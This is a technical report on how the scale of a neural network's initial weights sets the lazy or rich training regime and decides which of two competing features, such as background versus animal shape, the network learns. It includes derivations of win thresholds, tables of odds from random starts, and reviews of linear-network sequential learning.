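# How initialization scale affects which features a neural network learns

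## What initialization scale is and how it sets the training regime

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the network reproduce the labels on a set of examples, and it usually starts from random weights. Initialization scale, written σ, is the typical size of those starting weights, such as the standard deviation of the bell curve they are drawn from. When more than one rule fits the examples, σ can affect which one the network learns.

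A classifier is trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. The animal's shape and the background each predict the label perfectly, so a network can reach zero training error by using either one or a mix of both. These solutions differ only on images that break the pattern, such as a cow on a beach. Because their training error is the same, the learning procedure determines which one the network finds. The standard name for such a preference among solutions is inductive bias (Nam, 2024, *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*).

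Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network can use to predict the label. Suppose the label is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The animal covers less of the picture than the background does, so the shape feature is only +0.8 for a cow and −0.8 for a camel. A feature's predictive strength $s$ is the average, over the training examples, of the feature times the label. It grows with the feature's size and its correlation with the label. If every cow in the training set is on grass and every camel is on sand, the background has $s_1 = 1$ and the shape has $s_2 = 0.8$, so the background's predictive advantage is $\delta = 1 - s_2/s_1 = 0.2$. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that this average sets the order in which features grow in simple layered networks with small, equal starting weights.

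Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With squared error, the steps are proportional to the residual, the part of the label that the network does not yet predict. Two features that predict the same label share this residual, so once the network predicts the label from the background, the shape's weights stop growing. The random seed is the number that determines the starting weights.

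### Lazy and rich training

Write $f(w,x)$ for the network's output on input $x$ with weights $w$, and $w_0$ for the initial weights. As long as the weights stay near $w_0$, a first-order expansion describes the output well:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The network's first-order expansion around its initial weights $w_0$ is linear in the weights, although it can be a complicated function of $x$. The entries of the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ act as fixed features, and training only changes their coefficients. The expansion holds for any smooth network during the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the expansion holds throughout.

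The tangent kernel makes the consequences visible. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined it as the inner product of the output's gradients on two inputs, $K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w,x')$. It measures how far a step that raises the output on $x'$ also raises the output on $x$. With squared error and very small steps, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = \sum_j K(x,x_j)\, r_j,$$

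where $r_j$ is the residual on training example $x_j$. If $K$ stays constant, this is a linear differential equation. The residual splits into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and each component shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. Some shrink faster than others, but all of them start at once and none of them speeds up. This is the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, because the network then behaves like a kernel method, a classical technique that fits data using a measure of similarity chosen in advance.

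In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the kernel and the internal representation change substantially during training. A network with two weights shows how this depends on the initialization scale σ. Let the input and label both be 1, let the weights $a$ and $b$ start at σ, and let the prediction be $ab - \sigma^2$, which starts at zero. The kernel is $a^2 + b^2$. When σ = 10, fitting the label raises each weight to about 10.05 and the kernel from 200 to 202. When σ = 0.01, it raises each weight to about 1, and the kernel grows about ten-thousandfold. The gradient on $a$ is $b$ times the residual, and the gradient on $b$ is $a$ times the residual. Small weights therefore grow slowly at first, and growth in either one speeds up the other. This feedback is almost absent at σ = 10 because the weights hardly change.

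Chizat and colleagues turn this into a criterion by comparing what a single step does to the loss with what it does to the gradient of the output. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a large fraction while the gradient changes by a small one. For squared error it suffices that

$$\kappa = \|f(w_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f(w_0)\|}{\|D f(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $y$ stands for the labels and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In the two-weight example κ equals $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 0.005 for σ = 10 and 5,000 for σ = 0.01. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a large κ does not by itself prove that training is rich.

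The regime affects which solution training reaches, as well as how fast. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, with all weights starting equal. Very large initial weights lead to the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and very small ones lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. In the cow photographs, the first solution gives the background a coefficient of 0.61 and the shape 0.49, in proportion to their strengths. The second gives the background 1 and the shape 0. For a cow on a beach, the first model outputs −0.22 and the second −1. Both are wrong, but the first is less so because it uses the cow's shape as well as the background.

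### Weight size, output multiplier and width

Changing σ is the most direct way to change the regime. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network of $q$ layers built from these units without additive constants, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$. Chizat and colleagues show that such a network becomes lazy as λ grows, provided its initial output stays bounded. They trained a two-layer network to reproduce the outputs of a smaller one with three hidden units. With two-dimensional inputs and small initial weights, the trained units turned toward the three directions the smaller network used. With large initial weights, the units barely moved, yet the training loss came close to zero in both cases. In 100 dimensions, the test loss rose with σ and levelled off at the value for the linear approximation.

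An output multiplier has a similar effect without changing the initial weights. The experimenter subtracts the network's initial output and multiplies what remains by a constant. With a multiplier of 1,000, a change of 0.001 in the underlying output is enough to fit a label of 1, so the weights move about a thousandth as far. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduced the imitation experiment this way with 200 hidden units in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. At a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the target directions. At 30, they barely moved, but the loss still fell.

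Chizat and colleagues also applied a multiplier of ten million to widened image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy was 61.7% for the lazy VGG-11 network and 89.7% for the ordinary one. For a ResNet, it was 56.7% and 91.0%. These gaps overstate how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed. The linear problem was badly conditioned, so the lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% even on their training photographs. A different method with fixed random features scored 84.2% on the test set.

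Width, the number of units in each hidden layer, also affects the training regime. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the widths go to infinity, the tangent kernel stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. Each unit changes less as the network widens, but together the small changes are enough to fit the data. This result assumes that the last layer divides its sum over $h$ units by $\sqrt{h}$. If it divides by $h$ instead, the weights have to move further to produce the same output, and even an infinitely wide network can train in the rich regime. The learning rate matters too, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the regime of an infinitely wide network as the joint result of initialization scale, learning rate and width.

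Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, combined two of these settings into one condition. For networks with the $\sqrt{h}$ convention, what counts is the product

$$(\text{output multiplier}) \times \sqrt{h}.$$

Training is lazy when the product of the multiplier and the square root of the width is far above 1, and rich when it is far below 1. The last layer's weights take a time of the order of this product to change appreciably, while lazy training fits the data in a time of order 1. If the product is large, training therefore ends before the weights have changed much. If it is small, the weights start to change before the network has fit the data, and the kernel changes with them. Up to a constant factor, the crossover occurs at a multiplier of about 0.1 for a network 100 units wide and about 0.01 for one 10,000 units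 wide.

Geiger and colleagues tested the condition on 10,000 pictures of clothing, with multipliers spanning eleven orders of magnitude. After they rescaled the errors to a common range, the test-error curves for different widths coincided when plotted against the product. The kernel's total change reached the size of the original kernel at the same crossover. Their fully connected networks mostly did better in the lazy regime, while a convolutional network did better in the rich regime on CIFAR-10. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that, for some tasks, intermediate regimes can generalize better than either extreme.

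Woodworth and colleagues use α for the size of the initial weights, while Chizat and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues use it for the output multiplier. In both usages, small α means rich training and large α means lazy training, but the values are not interchangeable. In a two-layer network without bias terms, making the weights ten times smaller corresponds to making the multiplier a hundred times smaller. From here on, this report uses σ for weight size and writes out "output multiplier" in full.

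σ alone does not fix the regime even at a given width. Nam lists the scale of the inputs and of the target among the deciding factors, which fits the two-weight example, where a label of 1,000 would have forced even weights of 10 to move a long way. And as Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, point out, small weights can still train lazily if one layer's weights are much larger than another's.

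Ordinary image networks seem to begin in the rich regime. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the tangent kernels of standard networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The kernel changed rapidly for roughly the first 2,000 steps and then kept changing within a narrow range. These later changes were still useful, since switching to the linear approximation later in training generally gave better test accuracy than switching earlier. The paper also reports a case in which the kernel kept changing with no clear second phase.

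### Order, exclusivity and repeatability

Discussions of small initialization often run together sequential learning, winner-take-all selection and a deterministic win.

Sequential learning concerns time within a single run. The network learns one feature, the loss sits on a plateau, and then the network learns the next. Nam and colleagues analyze a case in which every feature accounts for its own part of the target, so a slow feature loses nothing by waiting and the network learns them all in the end. (The equations come with linear networks, below.)

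In winner-take-all selection, one of several sufficient features has nearly all the weight by the end of training, and the network hardly learns the others. This requires the features to compete to fit the same residual, as grass and cow shape do. A plateau in the loss is not evidence of winner-take-all selection, which can also happen without one.

A win is deterministic when the same feature wins from nearly every random initialization. Suppose 100 networks trained from different seeds each use a single feature, but 55 use the background and 45 use the shape. Selection is complete in every run, but which feature wins is close to random. Agreement between runs does not establish a deterministic win either, because lazy networks can agree closely on a mixture of features. Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks from different starts and found that the variance of their outputs fell in proportion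 to 1/width in both regimes, but this does not show whether any one feature had won.

Random initial weights can keep the stronger feature from winning. Let ρ be the ratio of the weaker feature's initial weight to the stronger feature's. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves ρ unchanged, so a smaller σ cannot remove the weaker feature's head start. It only gives the features longer to grow before the residual approaches zero. Woodworth and colleagues prove that in their model the relative sizes of the initial weights stop mattering as σ goes to zero, which suggests that the stronger feature would win from any start in that limit. But their bound for getting close to the limit requires exponentially small weights, and they suspect that experiments there may be computationally infeasible. At practical values of σ, it is still unknown how large δ must be for the stronger feature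 to win from nearly every start, and whether a smaller σ lowers that requirement.

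## Two features that predict the same label: how large an advantage decides the winner

With two features and one target, we can calculate exactly how large an advantage the stronger feature needs. The calculation below is this report's own. It starts from a standard separable equation, which *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) solves for features that each have a separate target. Here both features fit the same target. We still use the cow photographs as the example, where the background has strength $s_1 = 1$ and the shape has strength $s_2 = 0.8$, so δ = 0.2.

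### One residual for both features

We model feature $i$ as having a positive weight $a_i$ and contributing $s_i a_i^p$ to the output. The growth order $p$ is the number of trained weights between the feature and the output. If those $p$ weights start equal, they stay equal, so $a_i$ can stand for all of them. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) use the same reduction in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*. In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own chain of weights, and the chains meet only in the final sum.

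The two contributions have to add up to a target of size 1, which leaves the residual

$$r = 1 - s_1 a_1^p - s_2 a_2^p.$$

Gradient descent on $r^2/2$ with very small steps then changes each weight at the rate

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = p\, s_i\, a_i^{p-1}\, r.$$

(A chain of $p$ separate weights gives the same equation without the leading $p$, which only changes the unit of time.)

The residual couples the two equations, but it multiplies both of them by the same number. So replace the time $t$ by the accumulated residual $T = \int_0^t r\,dt'$. Because $dT = r\,dt$, the residual cancels:

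$$\frac{da_i}{dT} = p\, s_i\, a_i^{p-1}.$$

As a function of $T$, each feature's growth does not depend on the other feature. The other feature only affects the value of $T$ at which the residual reaches zero and training stops. A feature wins if it supplies more than half of the output at that point. Both contributions rise with $T$, so the winner is the feature that would reach a contribution of ½ at the smaller $T$.

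The solutions are

$$p=1:\quad a_i = a_i(0) + s_i T,$$

$$p=2:\quad a_i = a_i(0)\, e^{2 s_i T},$$

$$p\ge 3:\quad a_i^{-(p-2)} = a_i(0)^{-(p-2)} - p(p-2)\, s_i T.$$

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut provide an independent check on the last two. For $p = 2$, $\ln a_i$ changes at a constant rate in $T$, and for $p \ge 3$, $a_i^{-(p-2)}$ does. They describe the same training as a descent measured through a fixed potential function, and the derivative of that function is, up to constants, $\ln a$ for two layers and $a^{-(p-2)}$ for more.

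### One weight per feature: a fixed split

A linear model has $p = 1$ and usually starts at zero. When it does, $a_i = s_i T$, so feature $i$ contributes $s_i^2 T$ to the output, and the two features' contributions are in the ratio $s_1^2$ to $s_2^2$. In the cow photographs, the background supplies 61% of the output and the shape 39%. To supply 95%, the background would have to be about 4.4 times as strong as the shape, an advantage of 0.77.

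The growth rate $s_i$ does not depend on $a_i$, so a head start does not make a feature grow faster. If the experimenter subtracts the initial output, the split is the same for all starting weights and every σ. A smaller σ can therefore change the outcome only when $p$ is at least 2.

### Two weights per feature: a threshold that falls with σ

For $p = 2$ growth is exponential, and feature $i$ contributes $s_i a_i(0)^2 e^{4 s_i T}$. Ignoring factors of order one, its contribution becomes large at

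$$T_i \approx \frac{\ln\bigl(1/a_i(0)\bigr)}{2 s_i}.$$

Let the stronger feature start at σ and the weaker one at ρσ. The stronger feature gets there first if $\ln(1/\sigma)/s_1 < \ln(1/\rho\sigma)/s_2$, which rearranges to

$$\delta > \frac{\ln\rho}{\ln(1/\sigma)}.$$

The weaker feature's head start is ln ρ, regardless of σ, while the distance both features have to cover is ln(1/σ), which grows as σ shrinks. If the weaker feature starts with twice the weight (ρ = 2), the stronger one needs an advantage of about 0.30 at σ = 0.1, 0.10 at σ = 0.001 and 0.05 at σ = 0.000001. Solving the equations without the approximation, with $s_1 = 1$, gives 0.27, 0.098 and 0.050, so the approximation is decent at σ = 0.1 and very good at the two smaller values.

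A smaller σ lowers the advantage needed, but only slowly. For an advantage δ to be enough, σ must be below $\rho^{-1/\delta}$. With ρ = 2, an advantage of 0.1 requires σ below 0.001, and an advantage of 0.01 requires σ below about $10^{-30}$. The advantage needed shrinks as 1/ln(1/σ). Woodworth and colleagues find a remainder of the same order in their two-layer model, which loses its dependence on the starting ratio in the limit of small σ.

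When the two features have equal strengths, the exponentials cancel, so the ratio of their contributions stays at ρ² to 1 throughout training at every σ. If one feature starts with twice the weight of the other, it ends up supplying 80% of the output, whether σ is 10 or $10^{-10}$. For $p = 2$, a small initialization amplifies differences in strength but not in starting weight, so it does not create a winner from noise alone.

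The amplification is gradual. When the stronger feature is well ahead, the ratio of the final contributions is roughly

$$\frac{s_1}{s_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^{-2\delta}}{\rho^2}.$$

When the two features start out equal, the background in the cow photographs supplies 75% of the output at σ = 0.1, 95% at 0.001 and 99.7% at 0.000001. If its advantage were only 0.1, it would supply 81% at σ = 0.001. That counts as a win under the definition above, but the network has still learned a fair amount about the shape. At $p = 2$, winner-take-all selection needs a σ well below the one that puts the stronger feature ahead.

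All this assumes that ρ stays fixed while σ shrinks, as it does when an experimenter scales all the weights down together. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows that, in the two-layer case, if some starting weights shrink more slowly than others, the starting weights keep their influence even in the limit. The two-feature model gives the same result. If the stronger feature starts at σ and the weaker one at $\sigma^{0.9}$, ln ρ is always a tenth of ln(1/σ), and the stronger feature needs an advantage of 0.1 however small σ becomes.

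### Three or more weights per feature: a threshold that σ cannot move

For $p \ge 3$, growth is faster than exponential. A small weight hardly moves for a long time and then shoots up, at

$$T_i \approx \frac{1}{p(p-2)\, s_i\, a_i(0)^{p-2}}.$$

The starting weight now divides the waiting time directly, where for $p = 2$ it sat inside a logarithm. Comparing $T_1$ with $T_2$, the common factor $\sigma^{p-2}$ drops out, and the stronger feature wins when

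$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} > \rho^{\,p-2}.$$

With ρ = 2, the stronger feature has to be twice as strong as the other to win when $p = 3$, an advantage of 0.5, and four times as strong when $p = 4$. The exact threshold for $p = 3$ is 0.54 at σ = 0.1 and settles to 0.50 at smaller σ, so once σ is small, reducing it further doesn't change which feature wins.

The stronger feature wins more completely when $p = 3$ than when $p = 2$. With equal starting weights, an advantage of 0.1 and σ = 0.001, the weaker feature ends up contributing less than a millionth of the output when $p = 3$, compared with 19% when $p = 2$. When $p \ge 3$ and the initialization is small, the same mechanism also amplifies random differences in starting weights that have nothing to do with the data. If two equally strong features start with weights of 0.01 and 0.011, the one with the larger weight ends up supplying 99.9% of the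 output.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this contrast more generally in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*. They assign each feature a speed, equal to its correlation with the label, and a distance to travel, which depends on its starting weights. The feature with the shortest travel time grows first. As σ approaches zero, the distance still depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights in networks of three or more layers, but not in two-layer networks. When all three weights of a three-layer chain start equal, the distance is the inverse of the starting weight, which gives the condition above for $p = 3$.

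This may seem to contradict a well-known result about depth. Gissin and colleagues and Woodworth and colleagues both find that a two-layer model needs exponentially small weights to show the effects of small initialization, while a three-layer model needs only polynomially small ones. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) restates the finding and adds that each further layer brings the rich limit closer. Suppose two features have separate targets of 1.25 and 1, and the larger one must reach 90% of its target before the smaller reaches 10%. By Gissin and colleagues' bounds, the largest starting weight that achieves this is between 0.011 and 0.10 with three layers, and between about $10^{-22}$ and 0.004 with two.

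All of these results are for equal starts (ρ = 1), where the stronger feature wins and only the margin is in question. The two-feature model agrees with them on the margin. With equal starts and δ = 0.2, the shape keeps 25% of the output at σ = 0.1 when $p = 2$ and under 4% when $p = 3$. Depth sharpens the selection, but it also makes an unlucky random start more harmful. Someone who tests a deep model only from equal starts will see the stronger feature win clearly and repeatedly, with no warning that random starts can reverse the result.

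Waiting times differ between $p = 2$ and $p = 3$ as much as thresholds do. While the output is still small, the residual is close to 1 and $T$ is close to ordinary training time. For a feature of strength 1 and σ = $10^{-6}$, the wait is about 7 units of time at $p = 2$ and about 330,000 at $p = 3$. Reducing σ to $10^{-12}$ doubles the wait at $p = 2$ and multiplies it by a million at $p = 3$. A smaller σ therefore improves the stronger feature's chances at $p = 2$ with little extra training time, while at $p = 3$ it makes training far longer without improving those chances.

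Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that the waiting time scales the same way in networks with smooth activation functions. It is constant, logarithmic in σ, or a power of 1/σ. The scaling depends on how many layers start small, and total depth affects only the constant factor, so the waiting time of a ten-layer network with two small layers scales like that of a two-layer network. This suggests reading $p$ as the number of small layers too. But their theorem is about when a network leaves its first plateau, not which of two competing features gets ahead.

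### The odds from random starts

In practice nobody chooses ρ. It comes out of the random draw. Suppose that each feature's starting weight is the absolute value of an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The ratio of two such numbers has a very spread-out distribution, which does not depend on σ:

$$P(\rho > k) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{k}.$$

The weaker feature starts with more than twice the stronger one's weight in 30% of draws and with more than ten times its weight in 6%. Putting the two thresholds into this formula gives the chance that the stronger feature loses:

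$$p = 2:\quad \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan \sigma^{\delta}, \qquad\qquad p\ge 3:\quad \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\,(1-\delta)^{1/(p-2)}.$$

The $p = 2$ formula fixes the stronger feature's starting weight at σ. In a random draw that weight varies too, so the table also gives the odds from the exact solution with $s_1 = 1$. The last column lists the advantage at which the stronger feature wins from 95% of starts.

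| Growth order | σ | Stronger feature loses, δ = 0.1 (formula) | Stronger feature loses, δ = 0.1 (exact) | δ needed to win from 95% of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 2$ | $0.1$ | 43% | 41% | 0.51 |
| $p = 2$ | $10^{-3}$ | 30% | 27% | 0.27 |
| $p = 2$ | $10^{-6}$ | 16% | 13% | 0.15 |
| $p = 2$ | $10^{-12}$ | 4% | 3% | 0.08 |
| $p = 3$ | any small value | 47% | 47% | 0.92 |
| $p = 4$ | any small value | 48% | 48% | 0.99 |

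At $p = 2$, an advantage of 0.1 has little effect until σ is tiny. At $p = 3$, it has almost no effect at any σ. The stronger feature wins from 53% of starts, and each of those wins is nearly total. To win from 95% of starts, it would need to be almost thirteen times as strong as the other feature.

These odds are for a single weight (or a single chain of equal weights) per feature, which is the least favourable case for the stronger feature. If feature $i$ has many weights and contributes $s_i\sum_j a_{ij}^2$, then at $p = 2$ all of them grow by the same factor, so only the sum of their squares matters, and that sum varies much less than a single draw. With 100 weights per feature and a root-sum-square of about 0.1 in each group, the stronger feature with δ = 0.1 loses in fewer than 1% of starts, compared with 41% for single weights. At $p \ge 3$, having many weights helps much less, because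 the largest starting weight in each group outgrows the others. The outcome then depends again on two individual draws, although the largest of many draws varies less than a single one.

### Large starting weights: shares instead of winners

At large σ the weights barely have to move. The initial output would be far from the target, so subtract it, as in the earlier examples, and ask only how the two features share the change in output. Since $a_i$ stays close to $a_i(0)$, the weight changes by about $p\,s_i\,a_i(0)^{p-1}\,T$. Each unit of that change alters the output by $p\,s_i\,a_i(0)^{p-1}$. Multiplying the two, the change in output due to feature $i$ is proportional to

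$$s_i^2\, a_i(0)^{2(p-1)}.$$

This is the lazy sharing rule. For two layers, it agrees with the large-σ limit of Woodworth and colleagues, in which changing a coefficient is penalized less the larger its starting weight was. The rule raises the starting weight to the power $2(p-1)$, and the tangent kernel in their models grows with the same power.

In the lazy regime, with equal starting weights, the rule gives the two features shares in the ratio $s_1^2$ to $s_2^2$ for any $p$, as in a linear model. That is 61% for the background and 39% for the shape. The stronger feature doesn't get everything for any δ below 1. The split still depends on the starting weights, and for $p \ge 3$ it depends on a higher power of their ratio than in the rich regime. The stronger feature gets the larger share only if $s_1/s_2 > \rho^{p-1}$, whereas at small σ it needed only $s_1/s_2 > \rho^{p-2}$.

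The next table applies this to one random initialization in the cow photographs example. The background is the stronger feature (δ = 0.2), but the shape happens to start with twice the background's weight.

| Starting scale | Background's share, $p = 2$ | Background's share, $p = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| large σ (lazy) | 28% | 9% |
| $\sigma = 0.1$ | 39% | 0.8% |
| $\sigma = 10^{-3}$ | 83% | below 0.001% |
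| $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ | 99% | practically zero |

At $p = 2$, a smaller σ lets the stronger feature win even if the initial draw favored the other one, whereas at $p = 3$ it lets the draw decide the winner. Someone who wanted the network to recognize cows by their shape would prefer the second outcome. The stronger feature drives learning harder on the training set, but it may not predict the label as reliably elsewhere.

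*Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) finds a similar difference between the regimes in a quadratic model, although the model's features have separate residuals and do not compete. In the rich regime, the time to learn a feature depends only logarithmically on its starting coefficient. In the lazy regime, the time is inversely proportional to that coefficient, so a feature whose coefficient starts ten times smaller takes ten times as long to learn.

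Having many weights per feature also removes most of the luck from lazy sharing. For $p = 2$, each feature's share becomes proportional to $s_i^2\sum_j a_{ij}(0)^2$. With δ = 0.1 and one weight per feature, the stronger feature gets the smaller share in 47% of starts. This falls to about 15% with 100 weights and about one start in 2,000 with 1,000 weights. The ratio of the shares is then close to $s_1^2$ to $s_2^2$ every time.

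### What the thresholds assume

Starting with positive weights affects which features can grow. In a chain of equally sized weights, the product keeps its sign throughout training, as Bartolomaeus and Rauhut note for diagonal networks. If that sign is wrong, the feature's contribution shrinks towards zero and stays there. With random signs and one chain per feature, the weaker feature would be the only one able to grow in a quarter of all starts, regardless of δ. The usual remedy is to give each feature two chains and subtract one from the other, so that one of them always has the right sign. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis of chains with unequal weights, the smallest weight can pass through zero, so a wrong sign delays the feature's growth but does not prevent it.

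Equal weights within a chain matter for a further reason. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, show that in a two-layer linear network training preserves the difference between the squared sizes of the two layers, so the kind of imbalance that can make small weights train lazily does not go away as training proceeds. The value of σ in the thresholds then no longer tells the whole story. (Unbalanced layers have a section of their own below.)

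The equations also assume infinitely small training steps. For real step sizes, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that gradient descent, with or without random batches of examples, ends where training with infinitely small steps would have ended from slightly different starting weights, with the difference proportional to the step size. Such a small shift could change which feature wins at $p \ge 3$ if the two are nearly matched, but it is harmless at $p = 2$, where the starting weights enter through a logarithm.

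Training stops in this model because the loss is squared error. Classifiers often use losses that never reach zero, such as the exponential loss $e^{-f}$, where $f$ is the output in the direction of the correct label. Replacing $r$ with $e^{-f}$ in the growth equation leaves the solutions in terms of $T$ unchanged, but $T$ no longer has an upper limit at $p = 2$, so the stronger feature eventually overtakes the other from any starting point. This can happen very late in training. With ρ = 2, δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the two features draw level at an output of about 7,300, where the training loss is roughly $10^{-3200}$. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for diagonal networks in general. The regime depends on both σ and how far training has lowered the loss, and some of the limiting behaviour appears only at losses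 far below $10^{-100}$. In practice, the description of a classification experiment should therefore include the stopping point as well as σ.

The strongest assumption is probably that each feature has its own weights. In an ordinary fully connected network, the same weights carry several features at once. Rawal and DeWeese show that when such a network has a single output and starts small, all the features of the target grow together, rather than one after another, as it leaves the first plateau. They grow along one combined direction, in proportions that the target and the input data fix in advance. The features do not compete at that stage, so the thresholds above apply only where the architecture or earlier training has given each feature its own weights.

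Finally, both features here predict the label on every training example. If 5% of the photographs instead show cows on sand or camels on grass, while the shape remains reliable, the background's strength falls to 0.9. Once the network has fitted the label as well as it can from the background alone, the shape is still correlated with the remaining error, at a strength of 0.15, down from 0.8 at the start. The shape's weights therefore keep growing, at about a fifth of their original relative rate. The only solution with zero error gives the shape a coefficient of 1.25 and the background a coefficient of zero, so with long enough training the network ends up using only the shape, even though it learned the background first.

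## Linear networks: features learned one after another

Each feature in the two-feature model had its own weights. In an ordinary linear network, every hidden unit is connected to every input and every output, so no weight is specific to one feature. With small starting weights, the network still learns in sequence, but it learns modes of the data rather than individual features.

The modes come from the input-output correlation matrix, which contains the product of each input and each output, averaged over the training examples. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, one among the inputs and one among the outputs. Each pair is a mode, and its singular value $s_i$ measures how strongly the input along the first direction correlates with the label along the second. With one input and one output, the singular value is the predictive strength described earlier.

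Suppose the network that tells cows from camels must also tell day from night. It receives two uncorrelated inputs of size 1, the background and the brightness. The animal label is ±1 and the day label is ±0.5. The data then have two modes. The first links the background to the animal label, with strength $s_1 = 1$, and the second links the brightness to the day label, with strength $s_2 = 0.5$.

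### One growth curve per mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a two-layer linear network for whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. Their solution starts from weights that already line up with the modes. Let $u$ be the amount of a mode that the network has learned, which is the product of the weight carrying the mode into the hidden layer and the weight carrying it out. If the two weights are equal, then

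$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

The factor $s-u$ is the mode's own residual, and no other mode appears in the equation. The learned amount grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at $s$. If both weights start at σ, then $u$ starts at σ² and reaches half its final value at

$$t_i = \frac{1}{2s_i}\ln\!\Bigl(\frac{s_i}{\sigma^2}-1\Bigr) \approx \frac{\ln(1/\sigma)}{s_i}.$$

(The two-feature model gave half this time because it used one squared weight instead of two separate ones, which changes only the unit of time.)

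At σ = 0.001, the network has learned half of the animal mode at time 6.9 and half of the day mode at time 13.1. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about $2.2/s_i$, whatever σ is, so the first rise ends near time 8 and the second begins near 11. The squared-error loss starts at 0.625, drops to 0.125, stays there for a while and then drops to zero. At σ = 0.1, the two rises overlap and the plateau between them disappears. A smaller σ lengthens the wait before each rise, which separates the rises and makes the steps in the loss visible.

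Each plateau corresponds to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Between the two drops, the gradient is close to zero because the network has already fit the animal mode and its weights for the day mode are still tiny. The lazy regime has no such plateaus. With whitened inputs, the residuals of both modes shrink at the same rate, so the network learns 90% of each at the same time.

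Saxe and colleagues also trained networks from small random weights that did not line up with the modes. Their data set had 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 properties generated from a binary tree. The measured curves followed the formula closely, with some delay. A network with a smooth saturating activation function behaved similarly, though they warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

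Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, set out to explain the sequence without assuming an aligned start or whitened inputs. They proved that, as σ goes to zero at fixed width, the weights leave the saddle at the origin as if the network had a single hidden unit per layer, then approach a second saddle where the network has learned one mode. The proof covers almost every random start for networks of up to three layers and at least half of them for deeper networks. They conjectured that training continues to add one mode at each saddle. They could not prove this because the weights may arrive at the second saddle from an unlucky direction, and the argument that excludes such directions at the origin relies on the initial weights being random.

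### Alignment before the loss moves

If the starting weights are not aligned with the modes, they must become aligned during training. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, show that for small σ this happens during the first plateau in the loss. They take the term "silent alignment" from Atanasov and colleagues (2022).

While the weights are tiny, the residual is nearly equal to the label, and the equations are linear in the weights. The part of the network's map along mode $i$ then grows roughly as $e^{2s_i t}$, and this growth factor does not depend on σ. With mode strengths of 1 and 0.5 and σ = $10^{-6}$, the stronger mode has grown about 150 times as much as the weaker one by time 5, but its size is still only about $2\times10^{-8}$. Which direction the network will learn first is nearly settled, but the loss has not visibly changed. The time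 the weights take to align with the stronger mode does not depend on σ, whereas the time until the loss first drops is proportional to ln(1/σ).

The main addition of the 2026 analysis is that it treats random starts and very many modes together. Martin and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion, so that the network has a number of modes to learn that grows with its size. In a small network the loss falls in steps. In the high-dimensional limit the steps merge into a continuous front: at time $t$, the network has learned the modes stronger than about

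$$\frac{\ln(1/\sigma)}{t}$$

and hardly any of the weaker ones. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with strictly sequential learning, and someone who looks only for plateaus could miss it.

How cleanly the leading directions separate depends on the gaps between strengths. If a gap separates the leading directions from the rest, the alignment error falls exponentially with time. Without a gap, Martin and colleagues guarantee only that the error falls as $1/t$. Simulations with 500 input dimensions matched their limits well, but those limits are far from ordinary practice. One comparison started from weights whose squares were about $10^{-40}$.

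Their exact solution requires whitened inputs, with one weight matrix starting at zero and the other at random values. They expect the alignment phase to still occur without whitening, because correlations among the inputs hardly affect the equations while the weights are tiny. The order of learning after that phase is less certain, and with correlated inputs it may depend on the path that training takes.

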